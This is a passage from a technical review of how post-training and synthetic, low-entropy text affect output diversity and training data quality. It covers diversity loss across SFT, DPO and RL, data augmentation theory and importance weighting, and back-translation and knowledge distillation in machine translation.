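- *Think* learned to reason step by step. Its supervised stage used about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO followed, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and no KL penalty.
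- *Instruct* learned to answer directly. It went through the same three stages, but with supervised data from a broader range of sources. Its training started from the Think model after supervised fine-tuning.
- *RL-Zero* went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, in six versions with different rewards or training lengths.

Karouzos and colleagues generated 16 answers per prompt at temperature 0.6 for 15 tasks, including summarization, programming, mathematics, story writing and questions about contested values. They removed the Think models' reasoning before measuring the variety of the final answers. The table shows how each stage changed the average distance between embeddings, in percentage points of the base model's value:

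| Line of models | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

Su and colleagues advise against using average embedding distance, but the Vendi score also fell, from about 3.4 effectively different answers per prompt in the base model to about 1.8 in the finished Think and Instruct models. Counts of different n-grams, however, held steady or rose. On story prompts, Think's n-gram measure rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The stories used more varied wording to say more similar things, much as the commenter had suspected of text-davinci-003.

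When Karouzos and colleagues made the Think models answer without reasoning first, accuracy fell on the harder tasks but variety did not return. They conclude that the loss of variety is in the model itself and comes from its training data rather than the reasoning format. They point out that the largest loss came from imitating just two teachers.

Each stage of the Think and Instruct lines starts from the model produced by the previous stage, so the percentages don't measure how much variety each method would remove alone. Think had little variety left for DPO to remove, whereas Instruct still had 62 percent of the base model's variety and lost 23 percentage points. The supervised figure for Instruct also combines two rounds of fine-tuning. The first, shared with Think, left 38 percent of the base model's variety, and the second raised that to 62 percent, so supervised fine-tuning on broader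 data can restore variety as well as remove it.

The 93 percent for RL-Zero should also be read with caution, because reinforcement learning may have preserved variety in these models partly by changing them so little. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the RL-Zero models answered between 50 and 61 percent correctly, close to the base model's 56 percent and far below Think's 93 percent. Averages also hide large losses on single tasks. In the Instruct line, reinforcement learning removed 37 percent of the base model's variety on GSM8K, where a program could check the answers and one solution method dominated.

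These results settle part of the dispute by showing that reinforcement learning is neither necessary nor sufficient for a collapse. Supervised fine-tuning on narrow data caused most of the loss in Think, and RL-Zero used reinforcement learning without collapsing. But the results don't overturn the findings of Kirk and colleagues, who used a reward model. Training with a reward model favors narrow output more than training with the verifiable rewards used in the Think and Instruct lines.

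The effects of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are also harder to separate when other models write the fine-tuning examples. DeepSeek-R1, one of Think's two teachers, was trained with reinforcement learning. If that training had already narrowed its answers, Think would have learned the narrower range through ordinary maximum-likelihood training. Karouzos and colleagues did not compare the teachers' variety with that of their own base models, so we don't know how much of the 62-point loss came from the teachers.

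### Lost errors and lost correct answers

A model that stops making mistakes will give less varied answers, and this loss may be welcome. Karouzos and colleagues estimated how much variety is lost this way on six tasks where a program can check the answers. They compared the average embedding distance between all 16 answers to a prompt with the average between only the correct ones. If variety falls only in the full set, the model has mainly stopped giving wrong answers, but if it falls equally in both, the model has narrowed its range of correct answers.

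Suppose training lowers the distance among all answers from 0.30 to 0.12, a fall of 0.18, and the distance among correct answers from 0.20 to 0.10, a fall of 0.10. About 56 percent of the loss then remains when only correct answers are counted.

In the real models, this share varied widely between tasks. It was 83 percent for instructions with checkable requirements, such as a fixed format, and between 57 and 64 percent for mathematics. For programming, it was 38 percent on one benchmark and under 10 percent on another, HumanEval. The HumanEval figure may understate the loss, because Think's correct solutions were rather similar by a separate measure of program structure.

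Even the base model's correct answers were not very diverse. On GSM8K, it gave about 8.5 correct answers in 16 attempts, and these had a Vendi score of 1.7. The Think and Instruct models gave about 15 correct answers, with scores between 1.3 and 1.6. Their scores were lower even though the maximum Vendi score rises with the number of answers.

This loss of variety weakens a common way to improve accuracy, which is to sample many answers and choose the most frequent one. Such voting works best when different attempts make different mistakes. On GSM8K, voting over 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy by 24 percentage points but Think's by only 0.4. Much of that difference arises because Think was already right 93 percent of the time. But Karouzos and colleagues also compared models with equal accuracy on a set of algebra problems. One of the RL-Zero models had twice as much variety among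 its correct answers as a Think model that answered without reasoning, and it gained 15 points from voting, compared with 7 for the Think model.

Such a test can't be run on stories or contested questions, because they have no answer key. The Think line lost the most variety on two sets of questions, one about contested values (78 percent) and one about common misconceptions (79 percent). Its stories lost 63 percent of their variety, yet a language model used as a judge rated them above the base model's in more than 97 percent of comparisons.

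### Comparison with human originals

A model with less variety than its base model may still have as much as human writers, because base models can be more random than people. In *Domain Regeneration*, Ju, Blix and Williams (2025) compared generated text directly with human text. They gave models the first 256 or 180 words of Wikipedia and news articles and asked them to complete the text. For ELI5, an online forum where people ask for simple explanations, they gave only the question's title. The generated text therefore had roughly the same topics as the originals. They used instruction-tuned Llama and Mistral models with between 8 and 70 billion parameters, all at temperature 1.

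Ju and colleagues compared the full distributions of five properties in human and generated text: the reading difficulty of whole articles and four properties of sentence structure, such as how deeply phrases are nested. Their summary covers the Llama models on the three kinds of text, which gives 15 comparisons. The generated text had a smaller spread in 14 of them and a different average in 11. The human distribution had a long tail of unusually complex texts or sentences in 12 cases, and the tail was shorter in the generated text in 9 of these. Only nesting depth kept its tail, which remained in all three kinds of text, and on ELI5 its spread was about the same as in human writing.

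By most measures, generated Wikipedia and news text was more complex than the originals, while generated ELI5 answers were about as simple or simpler, so the averages did not all move towards one neutral style. In Ju and colleagues' interpretation, the models distinguish the three kinds of writing but exaggerate the typical features of each and leave out much of the variation within it.

Llama 2 also added conclusions and value judgements to Wikipedia articles, such as a closing remark that the letter "a" is "important and versatile". Its Wikipedia articles averaged 821 words, compared with 442 for the human ones. In news articles, it added quotations from famous people that weren't in the originals.

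Sampling at temperature 1 did not prevent the narrowing, which matters for anyone who wants to use generated text as a substitute for human text. Ju and colleagues tested only instruction-tuned models, so their results don't identify the cause of the narrowing or show whether the base models would have matched the human spread. The studies by Yang and Karouzos measure how far a model has moved from its base model, but not how far either one is from human writing.

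## Which assumptions of data augmentation does low-entropy text break?

*Data augmentation* enlarges a training set with examples not collected from real use. Early methods altered human examples, such as by swapping a word for a synonym. A text generator can write whole new examples, which developers add to the human ones or use in their place. They then train as if every example came from people. This does little harm if the generator's distribution q is close to the human distribution p, but q cannot be close to p if its entropy is much lower.

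### What a model learns from a mixture

Grover, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Bias Correction of Learned Generative Models using Likelihood-Free Importance Weighting*, describe augmentation as training on a mixture of two distributions. If a share α of the examples comes from the generator, the training data follow

r(y) = (1 − α) p(y) + α q(y)

and the expected value of a loss ℓ is

E_r[ℓ] = (1 − α) E_p[ℓ] + α E_q[ℓ]

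The developer wants a low loss on human text, E_p[ℓ], but training lowers E_r[ℓ]. *Beyond Real Data* (2025) gives the relation between the two:

E_p[ℓ] = E_r[ℓ] + α (E_p[ℓ] − E_q[ℓ])

The error from using the mixture is therefore the generated share multiplied by the difference in loss between human and generated text.

Collecting more data from the same mixture r doesn't remove this error. If s is the model's distribution, maximum-likelihood training minimizes the forward divergence D(r ‖ s), which is zero when s equals r. With unlimited data, a flexible enough model therefore learns r instead of the human distribution p.

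Suppose a developer has 1,000 human answers to the breakfast question and replaces some of them with the argmax answer, "coffee":

| Share replaced | Coffee | Tea | Juice | Entropy (bits) | Forward KL from human answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.49 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 1.43 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 1.05 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.33 | 1.20 |
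| 100% | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | infinite |

When half the answers are replaced, a model that fits the data perfectly has an average loss of 1.05 bits on the mixture and 1.69 bits on human answers. The lowest possible average loss on human answers is 1.49 bits, so a test set taken from the augmented data would make this model look better than any model can be on human answers.

### Support: the generator can produce whatever people write

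Suppose a bank uses generated messages to train a classifier to recognize reports of cards stuck in cash machines. Customers write "the machine ate my card" or "card gone, help", but the generator always writes "The ATM has retained my card". The generated messages don't include the customers' phrasings, so whether the classifier recognizes them depends on its design and earlier training.

Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026), in *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?*, analyse this problem for two-label classifiers. They assume that a given input has the same label probabilities in real and synthetic data. Their guarantee then depends on how large the ratio p(x)/q(x) can get. If the ratio is bounded, the guarantee improves with more data at the same rate as for real data. For a model class that contains the right answer, halving the bound on the excess error takes 16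 times as much data. If the ratio is unbounded but its square has a finite average over the synthetic data, halving the bound takes 256 times as much. If the generator never produces some of the real inputs, there is no guarantee. A flexible classifier can be almost perfect on synthetic data and almost always wrong on those inputs, however much synthetic data it is trained on.

They demonstrated the worst case with 32,200 generated counterparts of real photographs. A classifier they built to fail misclassified at most 0.5 percent of the generated images but 99.25 percent of the real ones. Classifiers trained in the ordinary way did not fail this way, and those with lower error on synthetic images tended to have lower error on real ones too. Error on synthetic inputs also gives a guarantee about error on real ones if the classifier can't change its output abruptly between similar inputs and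 most real inputs lie close to synthetic ones. Real text that closely paraphrases generated text is therefore a smaller worry than real text with unfamiliar expressions.

Sampling at a low temperature leaves every phrase some probability, but a finite data set may still contain no examples of a rare phrase. If people use a phrase once in 1,000 texts, it appears about ten times in 10,000 human texts. If the generator uses it once in 100,000 texts, about 90 percent of generated sets of that size don't contain it.

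### Proportions: common and rare things keep their shares

A generator can cover the full range of real data and still get the frequencies wrong. *Few-shot LLM Synthetic Data with Distribution Matching* (2025) attributes the gap between real and synthetic data to both incomplete coverage and misaligned proportions.

Developers can control some proportions. If 10 percent of the bank's messages report fraud, developers can request 10 percent fraud messages. But the real fraud messages might be split evenly between phone calls and websites, while 95 percent of the generated ones are about phone calls. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of mismatch. Under *target shift*, the label frequencies change but the distribution of texts within each label stays the same. Under *covariate shift*, the distribution of texts changes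 but each text keeps its label probabilities. Requesting the right number of messages per label corrects only target shift, so it doesn't fix the narrower range of texts that a low-entropy generator produces within each label.

### Independence: every example adds information

Suppose a developer estimates the breakfast probabilities from 100 human answers and generates 10,000 answers from the estimate. The share of tea in the human sample has a standard error of 4.6 percentage points. The generated set inherits that error, so its share of tea also has a standard error of 4.6 points. The generated answers provide as much information about how many people drink tea as 99 human answers would, but anyone who treated them as 10,000 independent human answers would calculate a standard error of 0.46 points.

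This happens even if the generator has lost no entropy. A large language model also adds information from its own training data, so its text can be more useful than in this example, but all the text it generates still shares its errors.

Low-entropy generation produces near-duplicates. *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) points out that a model has no memory across separate batches, so it keeps returning to the same high-probability outputs. In *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics*, Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares (2026) generated data for four language tasks and removed near-duplicates. To match the size of the human sets, they often had to generate 3 to 25 times as much text, partly because they used sampling settings that produce less varied text for the two grammatical tasks. If near-duplicates aren't removed, a random split can also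 put them in both the training and test data, and a classifier can then score well by remembering them.

### Labels: the text means what its label says

Developers often create labelled text by asking a model for an example of a given label, such as a positive film review. A low-entropy generator is likely to return a clear case, such as "An absolute triumph". People also write "Not bad, I suppose", which 60 percent of readers might call positive and 40 percent negative. If the training data lacks such reviews, the classifier learns to treat every label as obvious and becomes too confident about borderline cases.

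Lago and colleagues found evidence of this by recording how often a classifier labelled each example correctly during training. For sentiment and emotion, most of the synthetic sets were easier than the human ones. For sentence structure they were much harder, which suggests that the generated examples were of poor quality.

*Multi-Sample Prompting and Actor-Critic Prompt Optimization for Diverse Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) warns that raising the temperature, which makes the output more random, can also make labels less accurate. For example, a request for a positive review might produce a negative one, which enters the data set labeled "positive".

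Kuo, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Not All LLM-Generated Data Are Equal*, estimated how uncertain a label remains once the text is known. For financial sentences, this conditional entropy was 0.04 in human data and 0.23 in text from GPT-3.5. They interpret the higher value as greater diversity, but it could equally mean that the labels fit the text less well.

### Shortcuts: nothing gives the generated examples away

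*Human Texts Are Outliers* (2025) found that texts from language models are closer to one another than human texts are, and that the two groups are far apart. A classifier can therefore learn machine style easily, and will use it as a shortcut if it correlates with one of the labels.

Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023), in *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models*, trained detectors on human-written real news and on fake news written by both people and ChatGPT. Every machine-written article in the training set was fake, so machine style was a perfect sign that an article was fake. On the larger of their two data sets, ten detectors caught 98 to 99.9 percent of the machine-written fakes but only 56 to 78 percent of the human-written ones. The detectors also did much worse on true articles after ChatGPT had paraphrased them.

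Machine style remained a clue that an article was fake even after each generated fake was based on the title and description of a human-written one, which made the fakes more like human text and raised their MAUVE score from 0.01 to 0.72. Adding machine-paraphrased true articles to the training data did reduce the bias, because machine style then occurred with both labels.

### Importance weighting

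When the proportions are wrong but nothing is missing, weights can correct them. Multiplying and dividing the loss on human text by r(y) gives

E_p[ℓ] = Σ p(y) ℓ(y) = Σ r(y) [p(y) / r(y)] ℓ(y) = E_r[w ℓ], with w(y) = p(y) / r(y)

Training on the mixture with these *importance weights* therefore minimizes the expected loss on human text. In the half-replaced breakfast set, coffee gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.75 = 0.67, tea 0.3 / 0.15 = 2 and juice 0.2 / 0.10 = 2. The 750 coffees then count as 500, the 150 teas as 300 and the 100 juices as 200, which matches the human proportions.

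The derivation fails if r(y) is zero for an answer that people give. After full replacement, all 1,000 answers in the data are "coffee", and reweighting them cannot add "tea". Keeping some human examples prevents this in principle, because r(y) is then at least (1 − α) p(y). This also limits every weight to at most 1 / (1 − α). Kimura and Hino likewise note that weights with a mixture in the denominator are more stable than the plain ratio of two distributions.

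Large weights add variance because they give a few examples a large influence on the result. The effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², is a standard measure of this. It is 750 for the 1,000 answers with half replaced. With 90 percent replaced, tea and juice have a weight of 10 and the effective sample size falls to 190.

In this example, deleting the generated coffees would restore the human proportions just as well as weighting them. All the tea and juice in the repaired set comes from the human answers either way. Weighting is worthwhile only when the generated text contains something useful that the human sample lacks, such as correctly labelled phrasings that no customer in the sample used.

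### Estimating the weights

Nobody knows the true probabilities of human text, so developers have to estimate the weights. Grover and colleagues train a classifier to tell real examples from generated ones and convert its output into a ratio. For the mixture, if c(y) is the probability that an example y is human, then

w(y) = c(y) / (1 − α)

One third of the coffees in the half-replaced set are human, which gives 0.33 / 0.5 = 0.67 as before.

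The accuracy of the estimate depends on the classifier. If generated text has a style the classifier easily recognizes, c(y) is close to zero for nearly all of it, and weighting effectively discards it. Grover and colleagues describe a similar problem with images, where visible artifacts give some examples very small weights and increase the overall variance. They suggest raising the weights to a power below 1 or setting a minimum weight, which reduces variance but adds some bias. In their test on images of handwritten characters, adding generated examples with weights raised accuracy from 66.0 to 68.2 percent, while adding them without weights was not very effective.

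The classifier's probabilities also have to be accurate, and neural networks are often overconfident. In *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025) corrected their detector's overconfidence before using it to resample a corpus of human and machine text. Their method works only if the corpus contains enough human text.

Kuo and colleagues use a different weight, the probability of the label given the text in real data divided by the same probability in generated data. They estimate the real probabilities from only about 200 to 400 human examples. On the finance sentences, this weighting raised a classifier's accuracy from 77.4 to 82.1 percent. Training on a large human set gave 84.7 percent. But they derive the weights by assuming that the generated texts already follow the human distribution and only the labels need correcting, so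 the weights are not designed to fix narrow wording.

Even correct importance weights may have little effect on a large network. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018) found that their effect was noticeable early in training and then faded. After enough training, most weight ratios between 1:256 and 256:1 gave results indistinguishable from unweighted training. Penalizing large parameters restored some of the effect. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated some of these experiments with consistent results.

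A plausible reason is that a network that can fit every example perfectly does so however the examples are weighted. This should matter less when the data contains several answers to the same prompt. Coffee, tea and juice must share a total probability of 1, so no model can fit all three perfectly, and the example weights still determine the best compromise.

### Synthetic inputs and synthetic targets

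Many data sets consist of pairs, with an input x and a target y that the model should learn to produce. A generator can supply either side. In *back-translation*, for example, people wrote the target sentences and a translation model produces the source sentences. Graça, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing Back-Translation in Neural Machine Translation*, write the training loss for this case, apart from a correction for length, as

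−Σ p(y) Σ q(x | y) log s(y | x)

where the first sum runs over targets and the second over inputs. The generator's q(x | y) stands in for the true distribution of source sentences, and under beam search it gives a single source sentence a probability of 1. When the inputs are human and the targets synthetic, the loss is

−Σ p(x) Σ q(y | x) log s(y | x)

and the best model is simply s(y | x) = q(y | x), a copy of the generator.

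Suppose people order coffee in French in three ways, any of which can correspond to any of three English versions, and each language has the breakfast probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If argmax decoding generates the French inputs, the model learns all three English versions in the right proportions, but it has no training on two of the French phrasings people will send it. If argmax decoding generates the English targets, the model sees all three French phrasings but learns to give the same English version every time.

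Narrow inputs can also distort the output when one input fits several targets. Suppose "Hello" and "Good afternoon" are equally common in English. People translate "Hello" into German as "Hallo" 60 percent of the time and "Guten Tag" 40 percent, and always translate "Good afternoon" as "Guten Tag". "Guten Tag" should then translate back to "Good afternoon" with probability 0.71 and "Hello" with probability 0.29. An argmax generator translates every "Hello" as "Hallo", so a model trained on the resulting pairs learns that "Guten Tag" always means "Good afternoon", even though people wrote all the English.

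Li and Zou (2026) prove in *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* that mixing real and synthetic labels leaves a permanent error. In their model, real and synthetic data have the same inputs but different labelling rules. Suppose the average label for some input is 10 in the real data and 12 in the synthetic data. If a quarter of the labels are synthetic, training converges on 10.5, and adding more data with the same mixture never removes the error of 0.5. The resulting loss grows with the square of the synthetic share. Argmax targets have a similar effect on a language model. In the half-replaced breakfast set, the divergence of 0.21 bits remains however many answers the developer collects.

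Training on the synthetic data first and the real data afterwards can avoid this floor. Li and Zou prove that this order lets the error fall to zero as the amount of real data grows, because only real labels influence the final stage. The proof covers linear regression, so it supports this order for language models only by analogy.

### When the human distribution is the wrong target

If the goal is to produce correct answers rather than to copy human writing faithfully, the human distribution p may be a poor target. If pupils get a question wrong 30 percent of the time, a model trained on their answers by maximum likelihood will be wrong just as often. A generator that always answers correctly has lower entropy than the pupils and supplies better training targets.

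Zhang and colleagues similarly consider diversity less important in translation and summarization, where the goal is one good text for each input, than in general language modelling. Some results fit this view. In Graça and colleagues' experiments, the synthetic sentences that best matched human statistics did not produce the best translations, and Kuo and colleagues trained a better irony detector on generated tweets than on the human training set.

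A task with one correct answer still needs varied inputs. A model that solves pupils' problems needs only one correct solution to each, but it has to learn from as many kinds of problem as the pupils will bring. The solutions can also be too narrow, even if they are all correct. If two methods solve most problems and the generator always uses the more common one, the model gets no training in the other, which may be the only one that works on some problems.

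## What did machine translation learn from training on argmax and sampled sentences?

Machine translation provides the most controlled test of how low-entropy text works as training data. Researchers have trained the same kind of model on the same human sentences paired with machine translations, and changed only the decoding method. In some experiments, they also had the human translation that each machine translation replaced. Sampled sentences have often worked better as inputs and argmax sentences as targets, though both patterns have exceptions.

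### How back-translation works

Suppose a developer wants to translate English into German and has 5 million sentence pairs from human translators, plus many more German sentences with no English version. *Back-translation* turns the extra German into training pairs:

1. Train a model on the real pairs in the reverse direction, from German to English.
2. Use that model to translate the extra German sentences into English.
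3. Pair each machine-written English sentence with the human German sentence it came from.
4. Train the final English-to-German model on the real and synthetic pairs together.

The final model trains on some synthetic English inputs, but all its German targets are human-written. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), which describes a translation system for 1,600 languages, calls the method a standard technique and uses it to make training pairs from text that exists in only one language.

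### Five ways to translate the same sentences

Step 2 requires a decoding method, and early work mostly used beam search. *Understanding Back-Translation at Scale* (Edunov, Ott and colleagues, 2018) compared five methods by adding 24 million synthetic pairs to 5.2 million real English–German pairs. The methods were greedy search, beam search of width 5, plain sampling, sampling from the ten most probable tokens at each step, and beam search with added noise. The noise deleted about a tenth of the words, replaced another tenth with a filler token, and moved words up to three positions.

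The table gives each final model's average BLEU score across five sets of news articles. It also gives the perplexity of the English sentences under a simple language model trained on human English. The perplexity figures come from a separate experiment with a smaller back-translation model.

| English side of the added pairs | Average BLEU | Perplexity of the English |
|---|---|---|
| None (real pairs only) | 31.00 | 75 (human text) |
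| Beam search | 31.78 | 72 |
| Greedy search | 31.96 | not reported |
| Sampling from the top ten | 32.94 | 87 |
| Plain sampling | 33.51 | 500 |
| Beam search with noise | 33.43 | 2,824 |

The synthetic sentences that improved translation most were among those least like human English. Plain sampling raised the score by 2.5 points, about three times as much as beam search did. Beam-search text was only 0.06 bits per token more predictable than human text, while sampled text was 2.7 bits per token less predictable. One sampled translation began with "Mr President", which had no counterpart in the German.

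Beam-search text has near-human perplexity even though beam search removes the variety among translations of the same German sentence. The outside model scores only the English, and a large collection of different German sentences produces varied English under any decoding method. Removing the variety among translations makes the German easy to predict from the English, and the final model's perplexity on the beam-search pairs fell below 2 after five passes through the training data. Edunov and colleagues infer that the model can learn little more from such regular pairs. But pairs can also be hard to predict because they are wrong. If the English sentence were chosen at random, the German would be very hard to predict and the model would learn nothing about translation.

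Another experiment started with 640,000 real pairs and added either the remaining real pairs or the same German sentences paired with sampled English translations. The synthetic pairs gave 83 percent as much improvement as the real ones on news articles, and 67 percent as much on a mixture of text types.

Sampling's advantage depends on a good back-translation model. When Edunov and colleagues started with only 80,000 real pairs, beam search produced better training data than sampling. Their back-translation model scored 13.5 BLEU when trained on those pairs, compared with 24.3 on 640,000 pairs and 28.3 on all the available pairs. They suggest that the weakest model's translations were already so poor that the extra noise from sampling did more harm than good. This fits the earlier point that argmax decoding removes scattered errors, which matters most when a model makes many of them.

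### Noise as a label

The success of noised beam search is hard to explain by realistic variety, because deleting and shuffling words produces sentences people wouldn't write. In *Tagged Back-Translation*, Caswell, Chelba and Grangier (2019) proposed that noise helps by showing the model which sentences are synthetic. They tested this by leaving the beam-search sentences intact and putting a reserved token, or *tag*, in front of each one. Real sentences had no tag during training or testing.

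| Training data, English to German | Average BLEU |
|---|---|
| Real pairs only | 32.05 |
| Real + beam search | 33.12 |
| Real + noised beam search | 34.70 |
| Real + tagged beam search | 34.83 |
| Real + beam search with noise and a tag | 34.52 |
| Beam search only | 31.20 |
| Noised beam search only | 30.28 |

The tag adds no variety, yet it did as well as noise, and combining the two brought no further gain. When the training data contained no real pairs, the model had nothing to distinguish from the synthetic pairs, and noise lowered the score by 0.9. Caswell and colleagues also added noise to the real sentences, so that noise no longer distinguished them from the synthetic ones. Tagging the synthetic sentences then raised the score from 32.07 to 33.53.

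In the greeting example from the previous section, "Guten Tag" should translate as "Hello" 29 percent of the time, but in argmax pairs it always means "Good afternoon". Suppose these greetings are equally frequent in 5.2 million real pairs and 24 million synthetic ones. A model that fits the mixture perfectly then gives "Hello" a probability of only 7 percent. If the synthetic inputs are tagged, the model can learn separate probabilities for tagged and untagged sentences, so "Hello" keeps its 29 percent when the input has no tag.

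*Upsampling*, which means showing the model each real pair more often, reduces the same distortion. If the model in this example sees each real pair four times, the probability of "Hello" rises to 16 percent. Edunov and colleagues found that upsampling helped a lot with greedy and beam-search data but was unnecessary with sampled and noised data. But when they increased the sampled data to 226 million sentences, they showed each real pair 16 times as often as each synthetic one, which raised the share of real pairs in the training examples from 2 percent to about 27 percent.

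The clearest evidence that mixing real and synthetic sentences does harm comes from English–French, where Caswell and colleagues had 41 million real sentence pairs. Adding untagged beam-search data lowered the average score from 32.8 to 29.2, while adding the same data with a tag raised it to 34.1. The synthetic sentences therefore contained useful information, but the model could use it only when it could tell them from real ones. Caswell and colleagues trained each of these models only once and did not tune them. On English–Romanian, with 0.6 million real pairs, adding noise to the beam-search data lowered the score slightly, from 32.6 to 32.0, while tagging the data raised it to 33.0.

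The English-to-German model also learned to treat tagged sentences differently. Adding the tag to human test sentences lowered its score by 2.9 points and made it copy more words unchanged from the source, a known fault of machine translation. The share of copied words rose from 8.9 to 10.7 percent, compared with 11.4 percent in the back-translated training pairs.

These results refute the explanation that noise works by making the source sentences more varied. They don't refute the same explanation for sampling, because the main tests used beam-search output. Sampled sentences may be odd enough to show the model that they are synthetic, as a label would, but they also contain real alternative translations that beam search leaves out. Sampling from the top ten tokens gives some reason to think these alternatives help. It beat beam search by 1.2 points, even though its output had a perplexity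 close to that of human text and should therefore be harder to recognize as synthetic. A neural network might still recognize it, however.

The closest comparison of tags with sampling is between models from two separate research groups, each trained on more than 200 million synthetic sentences. The tagged beam-search model averaged 35.42 BLEU, and the sampling model of Edunov and colleagues averaged 35.28. The systems differed in other ways, so this small gap doesn't show which method is better. Caswell and colleagues acknowledge that sampling might be better than noise when there is a lot of data. A direct test would train otherwise identical models on beam-search and sampled sentences, each with and without tags.

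### Why the sampled sentences were so unnatural

The very high perplexity of the sampled English was partly due to how the back-translation model was trained. Many translation models use *label smoothing*. Developers train the model to give the next human word a probability of about 0.9 instead of 1, and spread the remaining 0.1 evenly over the whole vocabulary, as Edunov and colleagues did. Sampling therefore sometimes draws a random word that smoothing made more probable, while beam search is hardly affected because it considers only the most probable candidates.

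Graça and colleagues found that label smoothing moved about 7 percent of a translation model's probability to words outside the top 100. If this happens at every step, 77 percent of sampled 20-token sentences would contain at least one such word. In one of their examples, a sampled translation of a short sentence about a saga continued with an unrelated list that included showers, palaces and diesel.

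They then tested whether more natural samples make better training data. They kept 1 million real German–English pairs and replaced the German side of another 4.9 million with synthetic German, so that they could compare each kind of synthetic sentence with the human original. The entropy column shows how varied the German translations of each English word were, according to a simple word-by-word model. The perplexity column shows how well the final model predicted human translations in a test set, and BLEU is the average over three test sets.

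| German side of the 4.9 million pairs | Translation entropy | Perplexity on human translations | Average BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 2.60 | 5.77 | 34.3 |
| Sampling | 3.13 | 5.55 | 33.1 |
| Sampling, no label smoothing | 2.93 | 5.31 | 33.2 |
| Sampling only words with probability of at least 0.1 | 2.66 | 5.61 | 34.3 |
| Human originals | 2.91 | 4.50 | 35.4 |

Without label smoothing, the sampled German was almost exactly as varied as the human German. The model trained on it predicted human translations better, as measured by perplexity, than any model trained on other synthetic data, but its BLEU score was about a point below that of the model trained on beam-search output. Perplexity depends on the probabilities of all the translations people might write, while BLEU in these tests was computed from one beam-search output per sentence. Graça and colleagues suggest that more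 varied training data flattens a model's probabilities, which improves its perplexity but doesn't help it find one good translation.

Plain sampling scored lower than beam search in this test, although Edunov and colleagues had found that it scored higher with both fewer and more real pairs. The studies differed in translation direction, model size and the amount of synthetic data, and neither shows which difference matters. When Graça and colleagues used all their real pairs and added 4 million news sentences, sampling without label smoothing scored higher than beam search for translation into German (29.1 to 28.2 on the 2017 test set) but lower for translation into English (42.5 to 43.6 on the 2018 set).

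### Variety of words and of sentence structure

In *Exploring Diversity in Back Translation for Low-Resource Machine Translation*, Burchell, Birch and Heafield (2022) asked which kind of variety is useful when real data are scarcer. They used 202,000 English–Turkish and 4 million English–Icelandic sentence pairs, and back-translated each of 3 million sentences three times. They measured *lexical diversity* by comparing the words in the three versions, and *syntactic diversity* by comparing the grammatical structures with the words removed.

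Nucleus sampling from the top 95 percent of the probability mass nearly always gave the best final model. It raised BLEU by an average of 2.88 points over real data alone, compared with 2.24 for one beam-search translation per sentence. This advantage could come partly from having three times as many pairs. But both nucleus and plain sampling also often beat a set of 9 million different sentences with one beam-search translation each, so three varied translations of one sentence can help more than single translations of three sentences.

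On a scale of lexical variety from 0 to 100, the beam-search sets scored between 23 and 38, the nucleus sets between 79 and 89, and the plain samples between 84 and 92. Plain sampling usually gave slightly worse results than nucleus sampling despite its greater variety. It also produced far more invented words, so some of the extra variety probably came from errors.

To vary grammar separately from word choice, Burchell and colleagues fine-tuned three back-translation models to prefer different sentence structures. The models' English translations from Icelandic matched plain sampling in syntactic diversity but scored 77 for lexical diversity, compared with 92 for sampling. They were less useful as training data, which the researchers interpret as evidence that lexical diversity matters more than syntactic diversity. This evidence is weak because fine-tuning may also have changed the translations'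 accuracy.

All of these comparisons rely heavily on BLEU, and Bogoychev and Sennrich (2019), in *Domain, Translationese and Noise in Synthetic Data for Neural Machine Translation*, found that BLEU can mislead here. In many standard test sets, some of the source sentences are translations. On the 2010 French-to-English test set, adding sampled back-translations raised BLEU from 37.3 to 43.3 on source sentences that people had translated from English, but lowered it from 32.9 to 31.7 on sentences originally written in French. Four human judges nevertheless found the English more fluent in both cases, and saw no significant change in accuracy on the original French sentences. A difference of a point or two in BLEU may therefore reflect the origin of the test sentences as much as the quality of the translations. Burchell and colleagues saw the same effect in their results, though it appeared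 weaker for nucleus sampling.

### Argmax translations as targets

Back-translation uses synthetic text as the input. *Knowledge distillation*, which trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher", can use it as the target, where low entropy often helps. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, introduced a version in three steps:

1. Train the teacher on human translations.
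2. Translate every source sentence in the training set with the teacher, using beam search.
3. Train the student on these translations instead of the human ones.

*KD4MT* (2026), a survey of distillation for machine translation, still describes essentially this procedure.

For English to German, Kim and Rush used a teacher with 221 million parameters and a student with 84 million. With beam search, the teacher scored 19.5 BLEU, and the student scored 17.6 when trained on human translations and 19.0 when trained on the teacher's. With greedy search, the student's score rose from 14.7 to 18.9, so it no longer needed beam search. Greedy decoding with the student was ten times as fast as beam search with the teacher.

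The student became a much worse model of human translation. Its perplexity on human translations rose from 8.2 to 22.7, or 1.5 more bits per token. Its distribution also became far more concentrated, with the average probability of its greedy translation rising from 0.9 to 16.9 percent. Kim and Rush argue that this concentration explains the better translations, because a small model can't represent every way to translate a sentence, and training on one regular translation lets it focus its limited capacity on that one.

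Another method preserved more of the teacher's distribution by training the student on both the human translations and the teacher's probabilities for the whole vocabulary at each word. The student's perplexity on human text improved slightly, to 8.0, but its BLEU score with beam search was only 17.7. For this student, learning from the teacher's single best translation was much more useful than learning from those probabilities.

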